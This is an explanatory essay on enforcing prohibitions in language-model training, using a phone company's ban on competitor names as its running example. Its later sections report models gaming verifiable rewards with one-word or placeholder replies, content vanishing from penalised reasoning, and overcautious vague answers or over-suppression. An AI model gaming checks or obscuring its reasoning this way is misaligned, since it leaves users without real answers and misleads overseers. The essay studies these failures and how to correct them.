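A company with several bans can give each its own limit and multiplier. The ideal solution then multiplies the prior by $e^{(R - \sum_i \lambda_i V_i)/\beta}$, where $V_i$ is 1 if the response breaks ban $i$ and 0 otherwise. The multipliers affect one another because one response can break several bans. For example, suppose the company bans both naming a competitor and quoting its prices, and replies that do the first also tend to do the second. Raising the multiplier on names then reduces quoted prices too, so the multiplier on prices can fall. If the same replies always break both bans, only the sum of the two multipliers matters, and training can't determine a unique value for each.

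Limits can also be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose 10 per cent of customers ask about cheaper plans elsewhere, and the model always responds to them by either naming a competitor or refusing to answer. The company allows competitors' names in 1 per cent of all replies and refusals in 2 per cent. The two rates must add up to at least 10 per cent, but the limits add up to only 3 per cent. With a step size of 1, the sum of the two multipliers rises by at least 0.07 every cycle, indefinitely. The penalties eventually outweigh the reward, and the seven requirements have little influence on training. Capping the multipliers would prevent this but leave at least one limit unmet. The solution is to relax a limit or train the model to give a third type of answer, such as one that mentions cheaper rivals without naming them.

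Adding limits also weakens some of the methods. The barrier in L3Ms divides each weight by the number of limits. When $\mu$ is 0.1, a breached limit therefore gets a weight of 1.25 if there are eight limits, instead of 10 if it is the only one. A smaller $\mu$ makes up for this later in training. The error bound for CAID grows with the sum of the multipliers, so the guarantee is looser when there are many demanding limits.

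Experiments reveal little about how serious these problems are. Safe RLHF, RePO and HC-RLHF each limited a single cost, and L3Ms imposed two limits at a time. CGPO used several judges but combined their verdicts into one. These results can't show whether eight or twenty multipliers would stabilize, or how the violation rate for one ban would change as a developer added others.

Even if every multiplier settles, separate limits don't ensure that few replies break a ban. With twenty prohibitions and a 1 per cent limit on each, up to 20 per cent of replies could break at least one, or about 18 per cent if the violations are independent. To keep that total to 1 per cent, the company would need a limit of 0.05 per cent on each ban. Violations that rare are hard to measure, because a batch of 400 replies from a model exactly at the limit would contain no violations of a given ban about 82 per cent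 of the time. The company could instead set one limit on the share of replies that break any ban. That is easier to measure, but the single multiplier would penalise naming a competitor as heavily as leaking a card number.

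## Can a forbidden output be kept out of the prior itself?

A developer can keep a subject largely out of a model by removing it from the pretraining data, and that removal can withstand much more later training than a change made after pretraining. This has worked for specialised knowledge that should never be available, but it has worked badly for habits such as complying with harmful requests. It is unsuitable for a word that one company forbids and another needs.

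Penalties, limits and preference pairs usually act on a model that can already produce the forbidden output. The model acquires that ability in *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. The shorter stages that follow, called *fine-tuning*, start from the prior that pretraining produced, and a KL term keeps the model close to it. If the forbidden output were already less likely under the prior, fine-tuning could suppress it with a smaller penalty.

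### Labelling bad text from the start

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared several ways to do this. They trained small GPT-2 models, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. Each model had to avoid one of three things: offensive text, personal information, or Python code that breaks the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text, and the methods used the scores differently:

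- *Filtering* drops documents with a low average score and repeats the others to make up the number of tokens.
- *Conditional training* puts a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of each sentence. The model learns to predict both kinds, and the developer starts each response with the "good" marker.
- *Unlikelihood training* lowers the probability of every token in the low-scoring sentences.
- *Reward weighting*, which they tried in two forms, keeps all the text but gives high-scoring sentences more influence.

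If every sentence were labeled correctly, filtering and conditional training would both target the distribution of the training text conditioned on containing no bad sentences. But conditional training would still learn grammar and facts from the bad sentences, while filtering removes them from the training data.

Conditional training gave the best results overall. It reduced the average toxicity score of the models' free writing to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining. It also matched ordinary pretraining on most tests of ability, but not at writing code that works. Filtering came first or second at reducing unwanted text on every task, but on personal information and code it reduced general ability more than any other method. Unlikelihood training worked well against offensive text, though that model did very badly on a reading test, and it barely helped with personal information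 or code. Reward weighting came last, with small improvements and a significant loss of ability.

Korbak and colleagues also tested the effect of delaying the feedback. On personal information, a model that had conditional training from the start produced 0.0013 flagged items per character, or about one every 770 characters. (The detector flags the names of people, places and organisations, so many of these items were probably harmless.) The rate was 0.0018 when feedback began halfway through training and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. However, models that received feedback later also received less of it, so the experiment doesn't show that early feedback works better than the same amount of late feedback.

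### Why a later change can wear off

Later training can unintentionally undo a safety measure. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on ordinary web text, then fine-tuned it to refuse harmful requests. Few harmful requests succeeded after that, but 38.8 per cent did once the model was fine-tuned again on school mathematics problems. The refusal training had evidently suppressed the model's tendency to comply without removing it.

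*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls this tendency *elasticity* and explains it through data compression. The better a model predicts a text, the more it can compress it, so compression measures how well the model has learned the text. When further training disturbs the model, compression worsens more for a small dataset than for a large one. Pretraining data far outnumber the examples used to make a model behave well, so the model moves back towards its pretraining distribution.

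According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the theory also predicts that a model pushed further from that distribution returns faster, and larger models rebounded more strongly in the experiments. But the theory assumes a particular structure in the data, and the experiments did not follow the effect through all of pretraining and alignment. The theory also concerns further training, so if the telephone company never changes its assistant's parameters, the assistant can't drift back this way, although its prior may still make violations likely.

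Maini and colleagues tried changing the pretraining text. A classifier scored passages from 0 (safe) to 5, and the team repeated both rounds of fine-tuning on each new model.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Only passages with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| Safe passages and rewritten unsafe ones | 33.6 |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1 |
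| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0 |
| The same, with warning tags | 8.4 |

Removing all the unsafe text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained without such text can't learn how to respond to it. The loss of variety in the training data could also be responsible. The improvements in safety came from adding text, such as unsafe passages rewritten to explain their dangers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly adds synthetic text to the pretraining mix to improve the model's starting behaviour, and reports only a marginal effect on general ability.

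The warning tag in the last row is a special token that the team inserted at random positions in unsafe passages. A decoder can then discard the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag, so part of the final improvement may come from decoding. When only the fine-tuning data had tags, about 30 per cent of requests succeeded. That model had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten passages and refusals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of adding tags early. Maini and colleagues report no loss on standard tests of ability and no increase in needless refusals on one benchmark, though they mention a modest drop in helpfulness.

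### Removing a subject

Filtering has been much more successful against specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the total. A weaker version used a classifier in the last phase of pretraining to restore documents that looked harmless. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the missing subject when they had to rate each possible answer separately. Their scores on other subjects, common sense and reading did not decline overall.

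The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing subject through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about it, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, which alters a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, who might find it harder to obtain good training data than to run the training.

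Removing whole documents is wasteful, because a harmless article may contain one dangerous sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens when training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. One version let the model read medical tokens but never trained it to predict them. The other replaced those tokens with a blank marker, so the model could not read them either.

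With the second version, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. Compared with an unfiltered model, it did slightly worse in biology and about the same in other subjects. It could still relearn medicine, but needed 13 times as much medical text as a model treated with RMU, a method that disrupts a subject's internal representations after pretraining.

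Filters depend on accurate labels, and a few missed documents can teach a model a good deal. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, address this with *selective gradient masking*, which reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Their main experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. It worked as follows:

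1. When an article has the label "biology", the update changes only the reserved part, which consists of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer.
2. For a tenth of the other articles, the program switches the reserved part off, so that the model learns to work without it.
3. The remaining articles, which may contain some biology, update the whole network.
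4. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

Training on unlabelled biology text also changes mostly the reserved part, because the network already processes biology there. A smaller experiment removed Spanish from a bilingual model and measured how much had leaked into the rest of the network. The model's training included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after the reserved part was removed, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

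In the Wikipedia experiment, masking removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at any given level of general ability, but it slowed general learning by 5 or 6 per cent. The masked model took 350 fine-tuning steps to relearn biology, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 50 after RMU. It may have relearned slowly partly because it was slightly weaker overall. Shilov and colleagues call the results a proof of concept because they used small models and measured how well the models predicted text rather than what the models could do with the knowledge.

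Masking can remove more than a developer intends. *Gradient Routing* (2024), which used an earlier form of the method, assigned only 20 virology-related tokens to a removable part of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Removing that part also made the model worse at predicting other words in virology texts. This is useful for suppressing virology, but removing "Orange" in the same way might also remove facts about mobile networks or fruit.

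A newer version avoids repeating pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) works on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. The method trains hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove. It hides these experts while training on general text, aiming to make the hazardous knowledge in the original experts fade.

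### Facts, habits and single words

O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why filtering worked for biological threats but not for harmful requests. Precise facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A tendency to be rude or to comply with any request needs no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from many sources.

The ban on naming competitors fits neither category well, because a customer can supply the name. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models still wrote medical words when the prompt contained them, but almost always used them wrongly. If a customer asks whether Orange is cheaper, an assistant with no knowledge of Orange might therefore break the ban by repeating the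 name, and also mislead the customer by adding something false about the company.

Filtering also can't make the name available to the price-comparison site that uses the same model. Selective gradient masking comes closer. One training run produces two versions of the model, with and without the reserved part, and each business could use the one it needs. But the developer has to choose the subject before training, so this wouldn't help with a competitor that enters the market later.

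To follow a conditional rule, a model must also recognise when the rule applies. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with blank markers in place of medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. But all the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A rule that forbids one subject and permits the other would probably be hard to teach to a model that has learned about neither.

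Of the pretraining methods, conditional training comes closest to a conditional rule, because it keeps the forbidden text available and makes its probability depend on a marker. But its markers represent one standard that the developer fixes in advance, whereas the telephone company states its rule in words and may change it at any time. In the pink elephant experiment, fine-tuning taught models to follow such rules, even for new subjects. The experiments on filtering, tagging and masking did not test rules of this kind, so there is currently better evidence for using fine-tuning to enforce bans that come from an instruction.

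### Leaving the rule to the decoder

Kim (2026), by contrast, argues in *Constraint-Aware Training* that a model need not be trained to avoid tokens that a program will always block during generation. Kim mainly has computer code in mind, where a program can detect an undefined variable name. The blocking program, called a *prefix analysis*, takes the text so far and a candidate next token and returns whether the token is allowed.

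Let $S$ be the set of permitted tokens, $p(S)$ their total probability and $y$ the correct next token. The ordinary training loss splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(y) = \underbrace{-\log p(S)}_{\text{support loss}} \;\; \underbrace{-\,\log\frac{p(y)}{p(S)}}_{\text{constraint-aware loss}}$$

The support loss penalises probability on blocked tokens. Constraint-aware training drops this loss and keeps only the constraint-aware loss, which rescales the permitted tokens' probabilities to sum to one and then penalises mistakes among them.

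Suppose the telephone assistant has written "You may find a cheaper plan with", and the next word should be "another". The model gives "another" and "some" a probability of 0.3 each and the forbidden "Orange" 0.4. The ordinary loss is 1.20, the sum of a support loss of 0.51 and a constraint-aware loss of 0.69. If "Orange" rises to 0.9 and the others fall to 0.05 each, the ordinary loss rises to 3.00 but the constraint-aware loss stays at 0.69. With a single forbidden token, the support loss equals the unlikelihood term. Ordinary training on text that obeys a ban therefore already includes that penalty, and Kim's method removes it.

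Kim's first theorem states that minimising the constraint-aware loss fits the model's predictions, *after blocking*, to the training text. This partly answers the objection that a model under a block still writes phrases that lead up to the banned word. If the training text obeys the ban, such phrases should be rarer in it, and the model will learn to use them less. Ordinary training on the same text would have that effect too, so the case for the new objective rests on efficiency, which three further theorems address:

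- **Width.** Suppose the analysis permits at most $m$ tokens at a time, with $m$ at least 2, and the permitted set can be any $m$ tokens from a pool of at least $2m+1$. The list of numbers from which the model computes its logits then needs only $m-1$ entries under constraint-aware training, but $2m$ under ordinary training. Setting the relative probabilities of $m$ tokens takes $m-1$ numbers, while ordinary training must also be able to place any such set above all the other tokens.
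- **Depth.** Working out which tokens are permissible may take several layers of the network. An ordinary model whose average excess loss is at most $\epsilon$, for $\epsilon$ below $\log 2$, must have enough layers to identify the permitted set with an error rate of at most $\epsilon/\log 2$. The reason is that a model loses at least $\log 2$ whenever it gives the permitted tokens half the probability or less, so it can't do that often. Constraint-aware training has no such requirement.
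- **Data.** With the same number of examples, the expected loss after blocking is no higher under constraint-aware training than under ordinary training. This holds only under specific assumptions about how the model fits its data.

Kim tested each theorem on small models and an artificial language. In the width experiment, 12 of 61 variable names were permissible at a time, so the theorem gives a minimum width of 11 for constraint-aware training and 24 for ordinary training. Constraint-aware training reached an excess loss of 0.0004 at a width of 11. With ordinary training, the excess loss stayed above 0.8 until the width reached 24, and was still 0.054 at a width of 64. In the depth experiment, the model had to evaluate an arithmetic formula to find out which names were permissible. Going from two layers to eight reduced the loss from 1.1 to 0.53 with ordinary training, while the loss with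 constraint-aware training was about 0.00003 at every depth.

Those losses for ordinary training include the penalty for putting probability on blocked tokens, which makes the gap look larger. But constraint-aware training also did better when the program blocked those tokens for both models. In the data experiment, where the tokens were blocked for both, constraint-aware training on 2.4 million examples had about one-nineteenth the loss of ordinary training on 36 million.

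The savings would be much smaller for a ban on one competitor's name. Such a ban permits almost the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't meet the width theorem's condition that the pool be more than twice as large as the permitted set. If the model gives the name a 2 per cent probability at some point in a reply, the support loss there is only 0.02. Looking up a name on a list also takes far less computation than evaluating a formula.

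The decoder's advantage for the telephone company is flexibility. A program can block "Orange" when the prompt contains the rule and permit it for the price-comparison site, and adding a new competitor means adding a word to a list. But combining this with constraint-aware training makes the model depend on the program. Nothing in the loss discourages the model from giving "Orange" a probability of 0.9, so a deployment that left out the block by mistake could produce the name constantly.

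Many prohibitions also can't be checked exactly in this way. The analysis has to decide quickly, from the preceding text, whether to allow each token, and Kim assumes that it never rejects a token that occurs in the training data. Rules about syntax, digits and listed words can meet these conditions, but rules about meaning generally can't, because no list of tokens can identify a false claim, a legal opinion or dangerous advice. A judge model could replace the analysis, but it would have to assess many possible next tokens at every step, and its mistakes would block good text.

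Some violations also become apparent too late for blocking to help. Suppose the company bans quoting competitors' prices, and the assistant writes "You would pay 20 euros a month". The sentence is harmless until the next words show whose price it is. If 20 euros is what Orange, a competitor, charges, a decoder that blocks the name "Orange" leaves the price in place, and the model may attribute it to the wrong company.

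## What else changes when a prohibition is trained in?

Training a model to pass checks can make it worse at answering the question. In one experiment on five small models, the share of responses that satisfied every constraint rose from 27 to 45 per cent, but their average quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The model may still produce forbidden content by using a related word or by putting it somewhere that no check covers. It may also avoid the output where it is allowed.

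### Shorter answers

A ban can damage answers even when it appears only in the prompt. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven chat models on 40 questions, such as how vaccines work, each asked with and without a trivial ban, for example on commas, bullet points or the word "the". The experiment didn't train a ban into any model, so it only suggests what to measure when one is trained in.

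GPT-4o scored the two answers to each question side by side for how thoroughly they covered the subject. The bans lowered the average score by 17 to 48 per cent, depending on the model. Larger models did not necessarily lose less, since Llama-3.3-70B's score fell by 35 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B's by 26. Ten human raters, who didn't know which answer was which, found similar losses in the three models they assessed. In one example, a ban on commas cut an answer from 685 tokens to 297.

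Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also found that only half the factual claims in the unrestricted answers survived in the restricted ones. That probably overstates the loss, because two unrestricted answers to the same question would also differ in their claims, and the experiment didn't measure by how much. With bullet points banned, Mistral's answers were slightly longer than its unrestricted ones and scored only 3 per cent lower, but they contained just 59 per cent of the original claims.

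Three base models, which had been pretrained but not trained as assistants, changed much less. Average scores rose 7 per cent for Qwen and fell 8 per cent for Llama and 11 per cent for Mistral. The paper attributes the difference to assistant training, which it says ties a model's knowledge to a few templates for good answers. If a ban blocks tokens that a template needs, the model falls back on a short answer.

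The base models' scores also had less room to fall, because their unrestricted answers scored about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 or 9 for the chat models. Forbidding "the" still lowered Llama's score by 23 per cent in the base version, close to the 24 per cent drop in the chat version.

When the models answered freely first and then rewrote the answer to obey the ban, they kept 59 to 96 per cent of the original length, compared with 13 to 52 per cent when they answered under the ban directly. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the models are able to write longer answers under a ban but plan badly. However, the rewriting prompt also told the models to stay comprehensive, which may explain some of the extra length.

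There was further evidence of planning: a simple statistical model could predict an answer's length from the chat model's internal state before the chat model wrote anything. But the test mixed prompts with and without bans, so the statistical model could have done well just by detecting whether a prompt contained a ban.

The most useful finding for a developer is that the measured loss from a ban depends on how answers are scored. When GPT-4o-mini scored Llama-3.1-8B's answers one at a time, the bans appeared to lower the scores by 3.5 per cent. When it compared them in pairs, the loss was 23.4 per cent. A short answer can be accurate and clear, and a judge that sees it alone has no other answer to show what is missing. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, since the paired judge scored thoroughness and the single-answer score also included clarity. Even so, a developer who trains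 in a ban should compare the new model's replies with the old model's on the same prompts.

### Passing the check without answering

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested the effect of training itself. They trained models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, using GRPO with the pass-rate reward on about 95,000 prompts, each with one to five constraints that a program could check. GPT-5.6 Sol then rated how well each response answered the underlying request, which the reward did not measure.

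Two examples illustrate the fall in quality from 4.5 to 3.0. One prompt was to explain a piece of Python code without using any word more than five times. The original model explained the code within the limit and scored 7 out of 10. After training, the model answered only "config", which also obeyed the rule but scored 1. Another prompt was to explain relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence. The trained model wrote one sentence about the subject and then restated the rule.

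Yoon and colleagues found that quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the model had learned to satisfy the constraints. It also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model already satisfied them before training, so the loss isn't only an unavoidable effect of obeying more constraints. Constraints on words produced the largest gains in compliance and the largest losses in quality, and responses to those prompts became much shorter. The paper doesn't report results for prohibitions separately.

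The improvement also transferred poorly. On three benchmarks with broader criteria, the trained models beat the originals on only 14 of 45 measures.

Requiring every check to pass doesn't prevent this. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, used a conjunctive reward and describe four common shortcuts:

- copying a placeholder, such as returning "<<title>>" when the prompt asks for a title in double angle brackets;
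- filling a list with dummy entries;
- repeating a letter or word to reach a required count;
- copying section markers without writing the sections.

The telephone company's seven requirements rule out a one-word reply but still allow a useless one. Suppose a customer asks whether anyone sells a cheaper plan. The assistant could greet the customer, state the price, include every other required item and pad the reply to 60 words without addressing the question. That reply would earn the full conjunctive reward, as would a polite refusal with the same items, because none of the eight checks measures whether the reply answers the customer.

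### Related words and lost meaning

A model can also obey the wording of a ban by using another form of the forbidden word. The rules in the Taboo study covered any word with the same root as a forbidden word. When Gemma was given only the instruction, 2.6 per cent of its descriptions contained a forbidden word exactly as printed, and another 4.6 per cent contained only a related form. A program that searched for exact matches would have missed nearly two-thirds of these violations, and training that used it as the verifier would not have penalized the related forms.

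Candussio and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions still worked as clues. They gave each description to Gemma and gpt-oss-20b and checked whether the target word's first token was among each model's ten most likely guesses. The table shows the results for Gemma's descriptions.

| Method | Complied with the card (%) | Guessed by Gemma (%) | Guessed by gpt-oss-20b (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
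| No ban | 34.0 | 24.7 | 9.3 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.2 | 11.3 | 3.6 |
| Blocking tokens fixed in advance | 98.5 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Blocking words as they appear | 96.4 | 17.0 | 8.8 |
| Altering the internal state | 55.7 | 21.1 | 5.7 |

The instruction more than halved the success rate with both guessers. Blocking lowered it less, perhaps because an instructed model becomes overcautious and writes vague descriptions, while a blocked model has to find another way to say the same thing. Candussio and colleagues call guessing success "broadly stable" across methods, but these figures don't fit that description. The pattern was less clear when gpt-oss-20b wrote the descriptions.

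The last method used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many separate features. For each forbidden word, the researchers found the feature that responded most strongly to it. They pushed the model's state away from those features as it wrote, without mentioning the ban in the prompt. This was the least reliable way to enforce the ban, and it had side effects. About 45 per cent of the descriptions that people read switched from Italian to another language, and one description defined semolina as a small, hard lump on the skin.

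Human guessers identified the target from 23 per cent of the descriptions that models wrote under an instruction, 38 per cent of those written under blocking and 31 per cent of those written with an altered internal state. These percentages imply only about 64, 63 and 29 guesses respectively, so the differences could be due to chance. People guessed 85 to 95 per cent of the targets from other people's descriptions. But nobody tested human guessers on model descriptions written without a ban, so it is unclear how much of the gap between models and people the bans caused.

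### Where the forbidden content goes

Suppressing one output makes others more likely, and some of those may be just as unwelcome. In Taboo, the worst mistake is to say the target word, but neither the prompts nor the blocking program prohibited it. With reasoning on, gpt-oss-20b gave away the target in 4.1 per cent of descriptions when there was no ban. Blocking the forbidden words as they appeared raised that to 12.4 per cent. With reasoning off, blocking raised the rate from 12.9 to 17.5 per cent. These leaks may also have made some of the blocked descriptions easier to guess.

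Similarly, if training penalises only the name "Orange", a telephone assistant might link to the company's website or quote its advertising slogan instead. Either response would pass a check for the name.

Penalising content in a model's written reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative, because the content can disappear from it and still affect the answer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's reasoning. However, Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that graders did see the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models.

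### Avoiding the word where it is allowed

A model trained never to name a competitor may avoid naming one even when doing so is allowed, a problem called *over-suppression*. This can happen when every training prompt contains the rule, because the model is never trained to behave differently without it.

A model with only two adjustable numbers shows how. Let $u$ be the amount by which training lowers the log-odds of writing "Orange" under every prompt, and $w$ the additional amount when the prompt contains the rule:

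$$\text{reduction with the rule} = u + w \qquad\qquad \text{reduction without it} = u$$

If every training prompt contains the rule, the reward depends only on $u + w$, so gradient updates that start from zero change $u$ and $w$ equally. Lowering the violation rate from 44 to 1 per cent requires reducing the log-odds by about 4.35, with $u$ and $w$ each contributing 2.18. If the price-comparison site, which has no such rule, needs the name in half its replies, a reduction of 2.18 would leave it in only about 10 per cent of them.

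Paired examples would correct this. The developer trains on the same question with and without the rule and, when the rule is absent, rewards the reply that uses the name where it helps. The prompts without the rule push $u$ back towards zero, so $w$ has to produce all the suppression. A real model has billions of parameters, and the split between general and conditional suppression could fall anywhere, but training would still need examples both with and without the rule.

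In the pink elephant experiment, the trained models mentioned a subject as often as before when no ban applied. But the test used subjects that had not appeared in training, so it didn't measure whether the models had become less likely to mention the subjects they *were* trained to avoid. The training also covered about 2,500 pairs of subjects, so suppressing any one name everywhere would have lowered the training loss very little. If a company trained a model on the names of its own three competitors, suppressing those names everywhere would lower the loss much more.

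Experimental support for paired examples is limited. *Replay Failures as Successes* creates a similar contrast by deleting broken rules from prompts, but its results don't show whether the models still used forbidden words freely when no rule applied. A developer can easily check this by asking the same questions without the rule before and after training and comparing how often the name appears where it should.

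Blocking tokens can also rule out harmless words. One Taboo card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", an Italian exclamation. The program that fixed its list in advance treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as forbidden stems and blocked 2,171 tokens, including ordinary words that began with the same letters. The alternative program waited until the model had completed a forbidden word, then went back and made it choose another. This avoids most needless blocking but takes more computation.

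### Rewarding quality as well

The obvious way to stop a model from sacrificing quality is to include quality in the reward. Yoon and colleagues do this without a separate judge. Their method, CALIF, uses the original model's own probabilities to tell whether a response looks like an answer to the request. Before training, the original model writes one response to each request with its constraints and another without them. The method then calculates the average log-probability per token of each response, given the request alone. Call these $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. If $r$ is the pass-rate reward and $\ell$ is the same average for a new response, the new reward is

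$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

"config" is an improbable reply to a request for an explanation, so it falls below the range and gets no bonus. The range has an upper limit because very predictable text, such as a phrase repeated many times, also has a high probability. The table compares several approaches on the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning off.

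| Training | All-pass rate (%) | Quality (1 to 10) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Pass-rate reward | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Pass-rate reward plus a bonus for probability | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

The simple bonus for probability made quality even worse, because the model learned to write long, repetitive responses. CALIF preserved quality but lost about two-thirds of the gain in compliance, or a little over half across all five models. Some of the lost gain came from worthless responses like "config", but the difference would still matter to a company that needs a very low violation rate.

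A stronger KL term was a poor substitute. When Yoon and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.05, quality returned to 3.98, but the all-pass rate was only 23.0 per cent, barely above its starting point. A judge model worked better than the stronger KL term. With a 30-billion-parameter judge used to set the bonus, Tülu 3 8B scored 5.43 for quality and 26.9 per cent for compliance, compared with 5.23 and 29.8 per cent with CALIF. The judge-trained model had an advantage on quality because training and testing used the same scoring prompt.

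Training experiments thus directly support a quality term, though they used mixed constraints and no more than five per prompt. With longer lists, CALIF could score a response that breaks the ban above one that fully complies. A response that breaks only the ban still gets the bonus if its probability is in the right range. With eight constraints, it can earn at most $0.875 + 0.1 = 0.975$, just less than the 1 that a fully compliant response earns without the bonus. With twelve, it can earn 1.017. A developer could prevent this by awarding the bonus only when the response obeys the ban.

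The bonus also depends on how natural a response would be *without* the rule. If the natural answer names Orange, a reply that avoids the name may be less probable and lose the bonus. This risk is smaller because the lower limit comes from a response written with the rule in place, but that response may itself have broken the rule.

### Checking what the user wanted

Another approach is to improve the verifier so that shortcuts fail. Guo and colleagues add a condition to their conjunctive reward. A judge model infers what the user wanted and checks whether the response provides it. A response that fails this check earns no reward, however many others it passes. For the telephone company, this would add a ninth rule that the reply must answer the question.

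To test the extra check, the researchers wrote prompts that invite the known shortcuts and searched the responses for signs of them. They kept the search results out of the reward so that the model could not learn to evade the search too. The model took a shortcut on 7.60 per cent of these prompts, down from 14.53 per cent. This supports the method, but about half the shortcuts remained, and the search could find only patterns that the researchers had thought of.

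Adding a condition also means that fewer responses satisfy all of them, which is the main weakness of a conjunctive reward. Guo and colleagues limited this problem by discarding prompts that a model almost always or almost never passed, so that most groups of responses could provide a training signal.

The intent check would not catch a related form of a forbidden word, or a competitor described without its name, because such a reply may be what the customer wanted. The verifier for the ban has to cover those cases. A program can look for inflected forms and common misspellings, but paraphrases need a judge. A wider check catches more violations but may also penalise harmless text, as the stem-based blocking did on the Taboo cards.

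## What evidence would justify trusting such an objective?

A developer could reasonably trust an objective if it beat both a plain instruction and an output filter in a controlled comparison, and if several thousand realistic replies then contained no violations. No published experiment appears to isolate a prohibition, vary the number of constraints around it and compare training objectives. The closest studies test mixed sets of rules, most of which are requirements rather than prohibitions.

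### Holding the ban fixed

An experiment on constraint load has to add constraints without changing anything else that affects the ban, which is difficult with randomly chosen rules. Vasileva had to reject about 32 per cent of four-rule combinations and about 98 per cent of twelve-rule combinations because they were impossible to satisfy. The longest lists therefore leave out rules that conflict with many others, which can change the pressure on the ban being studied.

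Nested lists of constraints, each adding to the one before, would help. For the telephone company, the experimenter would start with a customer's question and the ban on naming competitors, then add constraints to the same prompt until it had twelve. The constraints would appear in random order, as in Vasileva's test, and every version would have the same word limit, because a longer reply has more places for a competitor's name to appear.

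The added requirements can still change the prior. A request to state the monthly price may lead the model to compare it with Orange's price, while a request for a help link probably won't. The experimenter should also run every list without the ban and count how often a competitor's name appears. If that rate stays near 40 per cent at every load, a rise in violations under the ban must come from the load. Repeating the experiment with bans on outputs that normally appear in 5, 40 and 90 per cent of replies would show whether load matters more for likely outputs.

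### Comparing the objectives

The comparison of conjunctive and pass-rate rewards by Yamashita and colleagues comes closest to the right experiment, but its main results don't include a separate penalty, a limit on violations or an output filter. A fuller experiment would start from one model and one set of prompts and compare six approaches:

| Approach | Settings to tune |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | wording |
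| Instruction plus an output filter | maximum number of retries |
| Conjunctive reward | none |
| Pass-rate reward | none |
| Pass-rate reward with a separate penalty | size of the penalty |
| Pass-rate reward with a limit on violations | the limit and the multiplier's step size |

The four trained models need equal compute, including the compute used for tuning. An experimenter who tries ten penalties and reports the best has used ten times as much compute on that approach as on the conjunctive reward. All four models also need the same KL term. Because GRPO's rescaling can cancel out the size of a penalty, the experiment should include a version of the update without the rescaling.

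The filter is a strong baseline. Suppose a prompted model breaks a ban in 13 per cent of replies, and a filter catches 90 per cent of the violations and triggers a new reply each time. The final violation rate is about 1.5 per cent, with an average of 1.13 attempts per reply. If a program can recognise every violation, as with a short list of banned words, the rate falls to zero. Training is then worthwhile only if it produces better replies or saves more computation than it uses. Training can help more with bans on meaning, which filters enforce less reliably.

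The experiment would also test the explanation for why a conjunctive reward might fail to enforce a ban. If a model's other mistakes weaken its incentive to avoid competitors' names, the gap in violations between the conjunctive and pass-rate rewards should widen as constraints are added, then narrow once the model meets the requirements reliably. A gap that stayed the same regardless of the number of constraints would count against that explanation.

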